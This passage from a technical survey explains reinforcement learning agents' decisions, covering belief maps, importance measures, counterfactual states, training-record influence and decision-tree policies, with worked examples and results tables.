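Yau and colleagues prove that the Q-value can be calculated exactly from the map and the rewards throughout training, provided that the map and the Q-values start at zero, the values are stored in a table, and each state-action pair has a fixed reward. The proof is by induction. The calculated value and the Q-value are both zero at the start, and each update changes them in the same proportion, so they stay equal.

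The map therefore also explains incorrect Q-values. Suppose the vehicle makes its first trip by road with a step size of 0.5 and updates the values in the order of travel. The road's Q-value is then −0.5, and its map contains half a visit to the junction and nothing after it. This map makes no sense as a forecast, but it correctly shows that the Q-value doesn't yet include the delivery.

The same property helped explain why an agent played blackjack badly. Yau and colleagues had trained it on a small, fixed set of games, and it stopped taking cards too early. The belief map showed that its values gave too much weight to going over 21. Simulating the game would have given the real chance of going over 21 instead of the inflated chance that led the agent to stop.

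They also argue that nobody could recover such a map after training. In their example, the agent chooses between two first moves, each leading to a different state. In each state, one action ends the episode with a reward of 2 and the other with a reward of 1. Both first moves are worth 2, so any method that predicts the future from that value alone must give the same answer for both and can't reveal which route the agent expects to follow.

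The argument is correct about a single value, but Yau and colleagues conclude more broadly that explanations of this kind are impossible after training. An analyst usually has more than one value. In Yau and colleagues' example, someone with the whole Q-table and the rules of the game can choose either first move, look up the best action in the next state, and work out what follows. The TPD researchers trained their predictors after the taxi agent had finished learning and got mostly accurate forecasts.

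The analyst can't recover the training history this way. Blackjack's rules and the bad agent's final Q-values are enough to simulate its future games, but to learn how often the outcomes behind those values included going over 21, the analyst needs something recorded during training.

The guarantee also doesn't hold for deep networks, because they start from random weights and the belief map comes from a second network with its own errors. The map is also hard to store, because every state-action pair needs an entry for every other pair. Yau and colleagues suggest instead predicting visits to a small set of human concepts, such as chess positions with a pinned piece.

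### Predictors trained beside the policy

The influence predictors of Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, learn from the agent's own experience during training but have no effect on its actions. Each one covers a single source of reward c, such as stairs or a goal, and learns

U_c(s,a) = |r_c| + γ maxₐ′ U_c(s′,a′)

The absolute value turns penalties into positive numbers, so a high value means the source is close or easy to reach. To answer "why not go up?", the method runs the agent's route and the user's alternative in a simulator or a learned world model. It then averages each influence along each route and reports the differences in words, for example that going up risks a fall on the stairs.

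Because the formula takes a maximum, the predictor for falls describes an agent that is trying to fall. At the junction, the influence of falling is 2 for the bridge and 0 for the road. One step before the junction, it is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, even if the vehicle always takes the road and never falls. The heads of the Hybrid Reward Architecture have the same problem. Averaging can also mislead, because a long safe stretch dilutes one dangerous step.

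Alabdulkarim and colleagues train influence predictors alongside the agent, and for this reason attribute a high degree of faithfulness to them. Learning from the same experience makes the predictors more relevant, but the agent doesn't use them to choose its actions and would act exactly the same without them. People who saw the explanations were better at guessing the agent's next moves, which is a benefit separate from faithfulness.

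*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) starts from a study of how people explain an agent's actions. Thirty participants watched agents play StarCraft II and wrote 240 explanations, most of which mentioned a future action that the current one made possible. The paper calls this future action distal. At the junction, driving to the pier enables the ferry crossing, which causes the delivery, so the crossing is the distal action.

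The method predicts distal actions with a recurrent neural network, represents the policy with a decision tree, and takes the agent's goals from a causal model of the task. The recurrent network may predict the wrong action, the tree may differ from the policy, and the causal model may contain a link that the agent never learned. The researchers tested the predictions in six environments with six learning algorithms. High accuracy would support a claim about what the agent does next, but not the claim that it chooses its current action in order to take the next one.

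### The agent's expectation, a forecast or a rollout

The table sorts the methods by whether the agent's choice depends on the prediction.

| Method | Does the choice depend on it? | What it reports |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal reward decomposition | Yes, through the sum | The retrained agent's expectation. In a PPO agent, it would be only the critic's. |
| Embedded self-prediction | Yes | The agent's expectation, in terms of the chosen features |
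| Belief map in a table | No | An exact account of the states behind the Q-value |
| Belief map from a deep network | No | A second network's estimate of that account |
| TPD | No | A second model's forecast of events |
| Influence predictors | No | How easily the agent could reach each source of reward |
| Distal explanations | No | A forecast from several models of the agent and the task |

If an accurate simulator can start from the chosen state, rollouts of the actual policy are better evidence of what the agent will do than any of these methods. The main error in rollouts is sampling error, which is easy to measure. A hundred simulated crossings would estimate the 0.2 chance of a fall from the bridge with a standard error of 0.04. A single output from a predictor doesn't come with such an estimate of uncertainty.

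One rollout is not enough to show the future the agent expects, even if it is the most likely one, which an earlier method by van der Waa and colleagues used. The most likely crossing of the bridge is safe, so an explanation based on it would never mention falling. Rollouts in a learned model are also weaker evidence, because small errors in each predicted step add up.

Rollouts can't replace the agent's own predictions in explaining why it made a mistake. If an embedded prediction puts the chance of falling from the bridge at 0.5 and the rollouts put it at 0.2, the agent has overestimated the danger, which may explain why it avoids the bridge. If a separate predictor disagrees with the rollouts in the same way, the most likely explanation is that the predictor is wrong.

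### Plans in the hidden layers of a Sokoban agent

The methods so far train new outputs. An agent may also form expectations in its hidden layers without being explicitly trained to. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for such expectations in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8 × 8 grid. A badly placed box can make the puzzle unsolvable, so thinking ahead helps. The agent is model-free, meaning it has no built-in model for predicting the next state. Its three recurrent layers each run three rounds of computation before every move, and each layer holds 32 numbers for every square of the grid.

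The researchers trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict two things about each square from those 32 numbers: the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square, if at all, and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. The probes did far better than similar probes that were given only the puzzle itself. Each had just 160 parameters, so they are unlikely to have computed the solution themselves.

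The probes' predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets when drawn on the grid. The routes grew over successive rounds of computation, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and sometimes changed when the first route was blocked. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before its first move, the probes predicted its later behaviour more accurately as the wait went on.

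A probe can detect information that the agent never uses, so Bush and colleagues also edited the hidden layers. The probe has a list of 32 weights for each class, such as "left" or "never". Adding these weights to the numbers for a square makes the layer represent that class more strongly there. The researchers built levels with a short and a long solution, marked squares on the short route as "never", and added a direction that pointed to the long route. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. Control edits used random weights of similar size.

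| Edited layer | Agent's route: probe | Agent's route: random | Box's route: probe | Box's route: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

These results are strong evidence that the agent uses the routes to choose its moves. After a successful edit, the probes also showed a new plan along the long route, so the agent seems to have replanned rather than just been disrupted. However, random edits also worked nearly a third of the time in most cases, and their success varied widely between sets of random weights. The evidence is weakest for the box's route in the first layer, where the probe's edits succeeded in 56.2% of levels and the random ones in 31.5%.

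Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates their consequences and acts on them. The edits are direct evidence that their agent acts on its plans. The evidence that it evaluates them is mostly individual examples in which it dropped a poor route for a better one. They also found that the agent began to benefit from extra thinking time at about the point in training when the probes could decode its plans well.

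This approach explains the original agent without retraining it, but the analyst has to guess which concepts to look for. Guessing is easier in Sokoban than in most tasks, because the network's layers have the same layout as the board and a plan can be represented as arrows on squares. The researchers also report evidence of planning in another type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

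## Important moments and the smallest changes that alter an action

The methods described so far explain a decision that someone has already selected. An Atari agent makes thousands of decisions in a game, and in most of them it hardly matters which button it presses. Understanding how the agent behaves therefore requires a way to find the decisions that matter.

### Ways to measure importance

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, proposed summarising an agent's behaviour with short clips of important states. A state is important if the best and worst actions have very different Q-values:

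I(s) = maxₐ Q(s,a) − minₐ Q(s,a)

The algorithm computes this gap at every step while the agent plays. If a state scores higher than the least important state in the summary, the algorithm replaces that state with the new one and the steps just before and after it. Agents often meet the same situation again, so a variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary. According to *From Actions to Words* (2025), this comparison can keep a less important state in the summary if it differs from the rest.

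Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, define a critical state in two ways. A state is critical if the entropy of the actor's policy is below a threshold or, under the second definition, if the critic's best Q-value exceeds the average over all actions by more than a threshold. They trained their agents with SAC because ordinary training may produce a policy that is nearly deterministic everywhere, which would make every state look critical.

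StateMask (Cheng et al., 2023) measures how replacing an agent's action affects the return. A second network, the mask, outputs 0 to keep the agent's action or 1 to replace it with a random one. Training rewards the mask for replacing as many actions as it can without lowering the return. *RICE* (2024) simplifies this by training the mask with PPO and giving the mask a bonus each time it outputs 1. A state's importance is the probability that the mask outputs 0 there.

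If the vehicle always takes the road, a random choice at the junction makes it lose 0.195 on average. A fully trained mask would therefore replace the action only if the bonus were above 0.195. The size of the bonus thus acts as a threshold, much like those Huang and colleagues use.

The mask can identify important moments that Q-values don't. Suppose the vehicle can avoid an obstacle by braking at either of two moments, and always brakes at both. Changing either action alone doesn't affect the return, so the Q-value gap is zero at both moments, but changing both actions causes a crash. The mask therefore has to keep at least one of them, although the choice may be arbitrary.

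### Where the measures go wrong

The table shows the measures for the junction and some harder cases. Low entropy indicates an important moment, as do high values in the other columns.

| Situation | Best minus worst Q | Best minus second-best Q | Best minus average Q | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junction, road 60% of the time | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.195 | 0.67 |
| The same, with a drive to the pier that the agent never chooses | 3.05 | 0.39 | 1.15 | 0.67 |
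| The vehicle is already sliding off the bridge | 0 | 0 | 0 | Arbitrary |
| Two identical lanes, and the actor takes one of them 99% of the time | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.06 |

The junction gets a low score even though one route has a 20% chance of a fall, because each Q-value is an average over outcomes. If the critic has a separate output for each reward component, an analyst can rank states by the gap in the falling component alone, which is 2 at the junction. Adding the pier makes the HIGHLIGHTS score almost eight times as high, though the agent's behavior doesn't change. *I Don't Think So* (2021) avoids this by using the difference between the best and second-best actions. It also builds summaries from states where two agents disagree, which are often more useful to someone choosing between them.

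Once the vehicle is sliding off the bridge, no action can help, so every value-based measure of importance is zero. StateMask's measure is also zero, because a random action makes the outcome no worse. A summary of important states could therefore leave out both the fall and the decision that led to it. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes HIGHLIGHTS clips as representative of an agent's best performance. In a study with Pac-Man agents at three stages of training, people who saw such clips ranked the agents more accurately than people who saw other kinds of summary. But anyone looking for an agent's failures would do better to select some clips by outcome, such as the last few steps before each fall.

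The two lanes show that an actor can be confident even when its choice matters little. If a PPO critic's baseline is too low, every trip makes the lane it used more likely, and chance can lead the actor to choose one lane almost every time. PPO's probabilities also become more extreme as training continues, so entropy falls even though the gap in Q stays the same.

Errors in the critic can make unimportant states look important. If all actions are equally good and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5, the average gap between the highest and lowest estimates is 0.56 with two actions and 1.8 with eighteen, the number on a full Atari controller. A method that searches thousands of states for the largest gaps will tend to pick the states with the largest errors. Forcing the alternative action in a simulator, as in the checks on the critic described earlier,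 would remove most of these false positives.

### Continuous actions and critics that estimate V

With continuous actions, an analyst can compute Q for a sample of possible actions. Huang and colleagues divided the steering range of a simulated car into 200 settings. Dividing the range this way doesn't work for a robot with eight joints, since even ten settings per joint give 100 million combinations. A random sample is enough to estimate the average Q-value, and the actor's own action can stand in for the best one. The worst Q-value is much harder to find and depends on how extreme the permitted actions are, so best minus average is a better choice here than best minus worst.

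Entropy is available for SAC and PPO with continuous actions, but it isn't useful for DDPG and TD3 because their actors are deterministic. Its value depends on the action's units, so measuring a steering angle in degrees instead of radians adds about 4.05. Huang and colleagues also found entropy less reliable than Q-values because an actor can exploit the way the environment clips actions. For example, if a simulator limits steering to between −1 and 1, an actor whose outputs vary from 1 to 5 has high entropy, but the car always turns as sharply as it can.

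If the critic gives only V, the analyst can estimate the Q-values by simulating one step, as in the earlier checks on the critic. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) did this for a small version of Pac-Man, averaging over the ghost's random moves. Without averaging, a single trial of the bridge would give a gap of 3.61 or 16.39 at the junction instead of 0.39.

### What people learned from critical states

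In the main study by Huang and colleagues, 60 people judged two SAC agents that drove on a simulated motorway. The better agent crashed about once every 700 steps and the worse one about once every 640, but the worse one also failed in some simple situations. For each agent, the researchers recorded 10,000 steps, grouped the most critical tenth of the states into ten clusters, and showed some participants the most critical state from each cluster. Other participants saw a one-minute video or ten random states.

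People who had seen the critical states said they would take control from the worse agent significantly more often than from the better one, while the other two groups did not distinguish between the agents. However, seeing the critical states also made people more willing to leave either agent in control, including the worse one. The differences in stated trust were not significant.

An earlier study with 72 people used hand-assembled sets of critical states from the game Pong. Trust dropped sharply when one of the states showed a wrong action, but not significantly when an important state was missing. A summary may therefore help people notice the mistakes it shows, but they can easily overlook states that the agent failed to recognise as important.

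### Drawing a state in which the actor chooses differently

Once an analyst has found an important decision, a natural question is what would have changed it. A counterfactual state is an altered state in which the agent would act differently. Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, generated such states as pictures for A3C agents on Atari games. They used only the actor, and their method works as follows:

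1. An encoder compresses each frame into 16 numbers. A second network, the discriminator, tries to predict the actor's action probabilities from these numbers, and training pushes the encoder to make that impossible. The 16 numbers then describe the frame without the parts that indicate the action.
2. A generator learns to redraw the frame from the 16 numbers and the action probabilities, so it has to get the missing parts from the probabilities.
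3. Another pair of networks compresses the actor's last hidden layer into a space where small steps still correspond to plausible hidden states.
4. To explain why the agent didn't choose action a′, the method starts from the compressed hidden state w₀ of the original frame and uses gradient descent to minimise ‖w − w₀‖² + log(1 − π(a′|w)). The first term keeps w close to the original, and the second makes a′ more likely.
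5. The generator redraws the frame with the new action probabilities.

The actor would choose a′ from the hidden state found in step 4, but it might not choose a′ if it saw the generated picture. The generator receives only the new probabilities, so it draws whatever usually went with them in the recorded games. For example, if the agent usually moves right when there is an alien on the left, the generator may add an alien when a′ is moving right, even if aliens don't affect the actor's choice. An analyst can test whether the actor would choose a′ by showing it the picture, but the actor needs four consecutive frames and the generator draws only one.

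Olson and colleagues asked 30 people to rate how genuine generated pictures and real frames looked on a scale from 1 to 6. The generated pictures averaged 4.00 and the real frames 4.97. In a second study, 60 people had to work out which of two Space Invaders agents was faulty. The faulty agent couldn't see its own ship but scored about as well as the other. Half the participants saw generated pictures. The other half saw real frames taken from 25 million recorded steps. Each was the frame most similar to the original, measured in the actor's hidden layer, in which the agent had acted differently.

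| What people saw | Picked the faulty agent before | Picked it after | Named the fault after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated pictures | 57% | 90% | 60% |
| Real frames | 63% | 47% | 17% |

The drop in the second row was not statistically significant, but the real frames didn't help much. Even with so many to choose from, the nearest frame often differed in many ways, for instance because the game had restarted. The generated pictures never changed the position of the faulty agent's ship, which made the fault fairly easy to spot. The researchers had adjusted the generator for this agent to make the changes more visible, so the results may be better than a user could expect when the fault is unknown.

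A later method, GANterfactual-RL, treats the task as image translation. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes it as translating a state into a similar one in which the agent chooses the other action. The method doesn't need access to the actor's hidden layers.

### Searching for the smallest change exactly

If a state consists of a few discrete variables, an exact search can replace the generator. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) measures the distance between two states by adding up the differences in numerical variables, such as coordinates, and adding 1 for each categorical variable, such as colour, that differs. Two states are neighbours if their distance is 1. The search starts from the state being explained and computes the policy's action in each neighbour. If the action is the same, the search continues to that state's neighbours.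 Otherwise, it records the state as a counterfactual and goes no further from there.

The states in which the policy chooses the same action form the robustness region, and the closest recorded states in which it chooses a different action are the minimal counterfactuals. This method requires no gradients or Q-values, and every result is true of the policy by construction. The policy has to be deterministic, so a stochastic actor could be represented by its most likely action.

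Elashkin and Grumberg applied the method to deep Q-network agents at different stages of training on a taxi game with 500 states. The table gives the number of states in the robustness region for two starting states.

| Starting state | Untrained | Half-trained | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| The taxi is at the passenger's location | 9 (drives into a wall) | 3 (picks up) | 3 (picks up) |
| The taxi has to drive to the passenger | Not reported | 1 (wrong direction) | 125 (right direction) |

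The pickup region contains only changes to the destination, which is irrelevant to whether the taxi should pick up its passenger. Moving the taxi by one square or the passenger to another stop changes the action, as it should. When the taxi is driving, the same direction is right for many combinations of taxi position, passenger location and destination. Elashkin and Grumberg conclude that regions shrink during training for actions that require precision and grow for navigation. Their examples fit this conclusion but cover only two states from one training sequence.

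They also examined a PPO agent that had to reach a goal in an empty room. The region for its decision to move forward had 16 states in one case and only 2 in another. They interpret the small region as a sign of brittle behaviour and a lack of confidence. But the pickup region has only 3 states and is correct, and the size of a region does not depend on the action probabilities. An actor can give moving forward a 99% probability in a state where changing any variable would raise the probability of turning to 99%. An analyst has to look at which changes alter the action and judge whether they should.

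The search takes longer as the region grows, so a shorter version stops once it has found all the closest counterfactuals. Neither version is practical for raw pixels, where the number of possible states is enormous and a change to a single pixel rarely means anything.

### Whether the state must be reachable and the change minimal

The states in Elashkin and Grumberg's regions may be unreachable from the original state, or may never occur in the game at all. An analyst can use any state to find out which inputs the actor responds to, but the actor's output for an impossible state may be arbitrary, as with the warning light that was on in calm weather. In the taxi example, the one destination of the four that changed the pickup action may well be the place where the passenger already is, which never happens at the start of a game.

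For other questions, the change must be more than just possible. An operator who wants the vehicle to take the bridge today needs a change that can still happen, such as waiting for the wind to drop. A different parcel would be possible on another day but doesn't help now. An analyst investigating a fault would want states that the agent encounters on real trips.

The closest change also depends on how the state is represented. Suppose the vehicle takes the road when the wind is 8 m/s and the parcel is ordinary, but would take the bridge if the wind dropped to 6 m/s or the parcel were urgent. The wind change has a distance of 2 and the parcel change has a distance of 1, so the method reports the parcel change. If the vehicle recorded wind on the Beaufort scale, the same drop would be one step, from force 5 to force 4, and the two changes would tie.

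Even with a sensible distance, the smallest change that alters the action may explain very little. Olson and colleagues found that the nearest point with a different action often produced a picture with no visible change. For their study, they therefore chose the alternative action that needed the largest change, excluding doing nothing. STACHE finds the smallest change that leads to any other action, which may not be the action a person asked about. Giving the closest counterfactual for each action would answer more of people's questions and show which alternatives the actor nearly chose.

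### Tracing an action back to training records

Counterfactual states show what the trained actor responds to, but not why it learned to respond that way. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, address this for PPO by scoring each record in the latest batch of experience. A record contains a state, an action, a reward and the advantage estimated for that action. Its influence on a target f is

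influence = Σ ∇f · ∇L(record)

where L is the PPO objective for that record and the sum runs over the updates that used it. A positive score means that the record pushed the weights in a direction that increases f. To explain an action, f is the log-probability of that action. To find out which records helped the agent learn, f is an estimate of how changes in the policy affect the return.

At the junction, the only weight is the log-odds of taking the road, and the road's log-probability rises with it at a rate of 0.4. Starting from a probability of 0.6 and using TD errors as advantage estimates, the influences on taking the road are:

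- A trip by road: 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.156 = 0.025
- A safe crossing of the bridge: 0.4 × (−0.6) × 3.766 = −0.90
- A fall from the bridge: 0.4 × (−0.6) × (−16.234) = 3.90

One fall therefore does as much to make the vehicle take the road as 156 trips by road. This supports the claim that particular experiences changed the actor in favour of the road, which Q-values alone can't show for a PPO agent.

If f is the return instead, the safe crossing has a negative influence, because its advantage estimate of 3.766 is far above the true advantage of −0.234. Hu and colleagues found the same pattern in trained agents. When they estimated the true advantages in a small grid game by simulation, many of the most harmful records had advantage estimates with the wrong sign and large errors. We can therefore use these scores to trace how luck or errors in the critic's estimates affected the actor.

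The return target uses estimates from the same batch, so it can share their errors. A batch with five crossings of the bridge has a 33% chance of containing no fall, and those crossings would then be scored as helpful. Hu and colleagues argue that errors in single records largely average out over the batch. In support, they report that removing harmful records before each update let their agents match ordinary PPO in 20–67% fewer training rounds, while removing random records made training worse. They tried several fractions of records to remove and reported the best, which probably makes the gains look somewhat larger.

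They also followed how a simulated car learned to slow down behind another vehicle. Early in training, the most influential records were those in which slowing down had a positive advantage or another action had a negative one, whatever the traffic looked like. Later, they came mainly from situations where the car was close behind another. Near the end, the influence scores were close to zero and mostly noise. Which experiences an analyst identifies as having taught the agent to slow down therefore depends on the stage of training they examine.

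These scores cover only a single round, although a record can affect every later update and the data the agent goes on to collect. *RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how the final policy would differ if one use of a record had been left out. It starts with the small change this makes to the weights and tracks that change through each later update. With a single weight, a learning rate of 0.1 and a loss with a curvature of 0.5, each update multiplies the change by 1 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, so about 8% of it remains after 50 updates. With many weights, its direction can also shift. In the game Lunar Lander, some records that seemed harmful in their own round proved beneficial several rounds later.

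Liu and colleagues tested the estimates by retraining agents without certain groups of records and correlating the predicted effects with the actual ones. On two simulated robots, the correlations were 0.19 and 0.22, compared with 0.06 and 0.14 for a method that ignores later updates. Including the effect on future data made almost no difference. The test covered only two consecutive rounds, and a correlation of 0.2 is low. The estimates can speed up training when an algorithm uses them to remove many records at once, but they are weak evidence that any single record caused an action. An analyst who suspects that the vehicle avoids the bridge because of a few early falls should retrain it without them, preferably several times, and see which route it takes.

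## Replacing the actor with a readable policy

Only the actor has to run after training, so the critic can be a large network that nobody understands, while the actor is a decision tree or a short program that a person can read. In a decision tree, each internal node compares an input with a threshold, and each leaf specifies an action. A tree for the junction might select the road when the wind is above 8 m/s and the bridge otherwise.

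A designer can get a readable actor by training a neural network and then fitting a decision tree to its decisions, which makes the tree a surrogate policy. Alternatively, the tree can be the actor from the start, so that training changes it directly.

### Imitating a finished network

The simplest way to imitate a network is to record its actions on its own trips and fit a tree to them. But the tree will make small mistakes when it drives, and these can take it to states the network never visited, where it has no examples to follow. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, therefore also collect states from the tree's own trips. Their algorithm, VIPER, works as follows:

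1. Run the network for several episodes and record each state with the network's action.
2. Draw a training set from the recorded states, choosing each one with a probability proportional to V(s) − minₐ Q(s,a).
3. Fit a decision tree to this set.
4. Run the tree for several episodes, label every state it visits with the action the network would take there, and add these states to the record.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times and keep the tree that does best in validation.

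The weight in step 2 is computed from the critic and measures how much a mistake in each state matters. If the tree takes action â in state s, the loss is V(s) − Q(s,â), where V and Q are the network's values. For tasks with a fixed number of steps and no discounting, Bastani and colleagues prove that the sum of these losses over the tree's own episodes equals, on average, the return it loses compared with the network. But a standard tree-fitting algorithm only counts wrong labels, so VIPER weights each state as if any mistake there were the worst one possible. The weighted count of mistakes then gives an upper bound on the lost return.

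If the network always takes the road, the junction has a weight of 5.39 − 5 = 0.39. A second junction where the wrong route costs 3.9 would appear ten times as often in the training set, so a small tree would use its few splits to choose correctly there. For a network that always takes its best action, the weight equals the importance score from HIGHLIGHTS, so an action that the tree would never choose can inflate the weight in the same way.

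Bastani and colleagues tested VIPER on Atari Pong, using seven numbers to describe the ball and the paddle. A tree with 769 nodes matched the perfect score of the deep Q-network it imitated. DAGGER, which collects data the same way but doesn't use VIPER's weights, needed 7,967 nodes. On a cart-pole task, three nodes were enough for a perfect score. On a simulated running robot, a tree with 9,757 nodes had a return of 4,014, compared with 4,189 for the network. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) also describes VIPER's trees as much smaller than DAGGER's, but reports that they don't offer the best trade-off between size and performance.

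### When the critic estimates only V

VIPER's weight requires a Q-value for every action, which a PPO agent doesn't have. For such agents, Bastani and colleagues use log π(a|s) in place of Q(s,a). This works well for a fully trained discrete SAC agent, because the difference between two actions' log-probabilities equals the difference between their Q-values divided by the temperature. For a PPO agent, the weight measures how strongly the actor favors some actions over others, rather than how much return a mistake would lose.

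If V is the value of the preferred action, an actor that takes the road at the junction with probability 0.6 gives a weight of ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. Longer training alone can raise the probability to 0.99 and the weight to 4.60, although a mistake still lowers the expected return by 0.39. A harmless choice that the agent has made thousands of times may therefore receive a larger weight than a rare and dangerous one. Q-values estimated in a simulator, as described earlier, would avoid this problem.

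This might be one reason the weights don't always help. In *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) compared VIPER with plain imitation for trees of depth 5. VIPER scored 457 on Cart Pole and −200 on Lunar Lander, while plain imitation scored 446 and −197. Their main experiments used PPO, so the weights probably came from action probabilities. Another possible reason is that trees this small can't imitate the networks well, whichever states they learn from.

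### Programs instead of trees

A program can express rules that are awkward to write as a tree, such as a steering correction proportional to the car's distance from the centre line. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) search for programs that imitate a trained network. The user first supplies a sketch, which is a grammar that limits the program's form. For a simulated racing car, the sketch allowed if-statements that choose between standard controllers, each of which reacts to the current error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change.

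The search generates programs similar to the current one and tunes their numbers so that their actions match the network's as closely as possible. It then runs the best program for a lap, records the action the network would have taken at each point, and adds these actions to the data. Without this last step, twelve hours of searching found no program that could complete a lap.

One of the resulting programs controls acceleration and uses only two of the 29 sensors. It aims for an engine speed of 0.44 (on the simulator's scale) if the car is almost exactly on the centre line, and 0.40 otherwise. A reader can see at once that the car eases off when it drifts from the centre.

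The programs were slower than the network, by 13% on one track and 45% on a harder one. But on four tracks that neither had seen, the programs finished and the network crashed every time. The network was a DDPG agent and so had a critic, but the search for programs didn't use it. The search therefore counted a given steering error the same on a straight as on a sharp bend.

### Soft trees trained by policy gradient

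Imitation can force a tree to copy a strategy that only a large network can carry out well. Training the tree directly avoids this, but a tree has no useful gradient. A small change to a threshold usually leaves the actions the same, and otherwise changes them abruptly.

Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, make each decision gradual. A node takes its first branch with weight

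μ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(β·x − φ)))

where x is the list of inputs, β gives a weight to each input, φ is the threshold and α, here, sets how sharp the decision is. The second branch gets weight 1 − μ, and the tree's output is the weighted average of its leaves. PPO can then train the tree like any other actor.

Silva and colleagues also examined whether such a tree works better as an actor or as a Q-function. In a four-state example, Q-learning had five thresholds at which the updates cancelled out, only one of which was correct. The policy gradient had just one, very close to the correct value, so they recommend the policy gradient.

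A soft tree is still hard to read, because every node mixes several inputs and every leaf contributes to every decision. So after training, Silva and colleagues keep only the input with the largest weight at each node and only the most likely action at each leaf. This can change what the agent does. Suppose α is 1 and a node tests whether 0.6 × wind + 0.5 × rain is above 6. Its first leaf gives the road a probability of 0.9, and its second gives it 0.2. With a wind of 8 and rain of 6, μ is 0.86 and the vehicle takes the road 80% of the time. The simplified node tests only whether the wind is above 6/0.6 = 10. Since the wind is 8, the vehicle now always takes the bridge.

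| Average return | Cart Pole | Lunar Lander | Wildfire tracking | StarCraft II task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 500 | 87.7 | −86.7 | 6.6 |
| Soft tree | 500 | 97.9 | −32.0 | 6.6 |
| Soft tree after simplification | 499.5 | −88 | −36.4 | 4.2 |
| Tree fitted to the best model's actions | 66.3 | −280.9 | −67.9 | −3.0 |

The soft trees did at least as well as the networks, but people would read the simplified versions, and simplifying lowered the score on Lunar Lander by 186 points. *Improving the Intrinsic Interpretability of Differentiable Decision Trees through Euclidean Feature-Concentration Regularisation* (2026) addresses part of this problem during training by encouraging each node to rely on a few inputs. Its actor is a tree trained with PPO, and its critic is a neural network used only for training.

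### Hiding the state from the actor but not the critic

*Iterative Bounding MDPs* (Topin, Milani and colleagues, 2021) keeps a neural actor during training but restricts its information so that it can only behave like a decision tree. The actor receives only a lower and an upper bound on each input. At every step it can either act or, for a small penalty, test whether an input is above some value, which tightens the bounds. The bounds reset after it acts.

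Suppose the wind is on a scale from 0 to 1, so the bounds start at 0 and 1. If the actor tests whether the wind is above 0.5 and it is, the bounds become 0.5 and 1. Winds of 0.7 and 0.9 now give the same bounds, so the actor must choose the same action for both unless it runs another test. Each test is a node of a tree and each action is a leaf. To extract this tree, which is an exact copy of the actor, an analyst gives the trained actor the widest bounds, follows both results of each test, and stops wherever the actor acts.

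The critic needs more information than the actor. Because the bounds reset after every action, a critic given only the bounds would assign the same value to the middle and last stretches of the road. Topin and colleagues therefore give the critic the full state as well. The tree remains valid because the critic isn't part of it.

They tested the method on a road with three lanes. The first lane gives 10% less reward, and the other two have potholes that subtract 5 each. With PPO, the trees had an average depth of 1.04 and a return of 45.39 out of a possible 50. Staying in the first lane throughout would give about 45, so these trees had learned little more than to do that. A version based on Q-learning reached a return of 49.18 with a depth of 9.74, while VIPER with a deep Q-network reached 46.30 with a depth of 6.00.

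When Topin and colleagues limited tree depth, their trees that were too shallow to avoid the potholes stayed in the first lane. VIPER's trees, which were trained to copy an expert that wove between the potholes, did worse.

The method makes learning harder, because the agent has to learn which questions to ask as well as how to act. Marton and colleagues consider it limited to very simple tasks. *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects that it requires knowledge of the underlying decision process. This objection seems too strong, since the actor's questions require only the range of each input, not transition probabilities. The paper's own method rebuilds an ordinary tree at each step of policy optimisation. It performed about as well as VIPER, and in 4 of 17 environments one of the tree methods beat the neural networks.

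### SYMPOL: the same tree in training and in use

Marton and colleagues' method, SYMPOL, trains an ordinary decision tree with PPO. When the tree chooses an action, each node compares one input with a threshold and rounds the result to yes or no. When the algorithm computes gradients, it ignores the rounding and uses the slope of the smooth function that was rounded. This makes the gradients approximate, but the tree that collects the experience is also the one people read, so there is no later conversion step that could change the policy.

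SYMPOL's critic is an ordinary neural network. Performance fell when the actor and critic had the same architecture. Trees are less stable to train than networks, because changing the first split can send every state down a different path. SYMPOL therefore collects more experience between updates as training goes on.

The table gives average returns from five training runs. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) presents the same evaluation.

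| Actor | Average nodes | Cart Pole | Acrobot | Lunar Lander | Mountain Car | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SYMPOL | 50.5 | 500 | −80 | −57 | 94 | −323 |
| Imitation tree, depth 5 | 60.3 | 446 | −97 | −197 | 97 | −1,251 |
| Imitation tree, depth 8 | 291.6 | 476 | −75 | −150 | 96 | −854 |
| Soft tree after simplification | 16.5 | 128 | −205 | −221 | −10 | −1,343 |
| Neural network | – | 500 | −72 | 241 | 95 | −191 |

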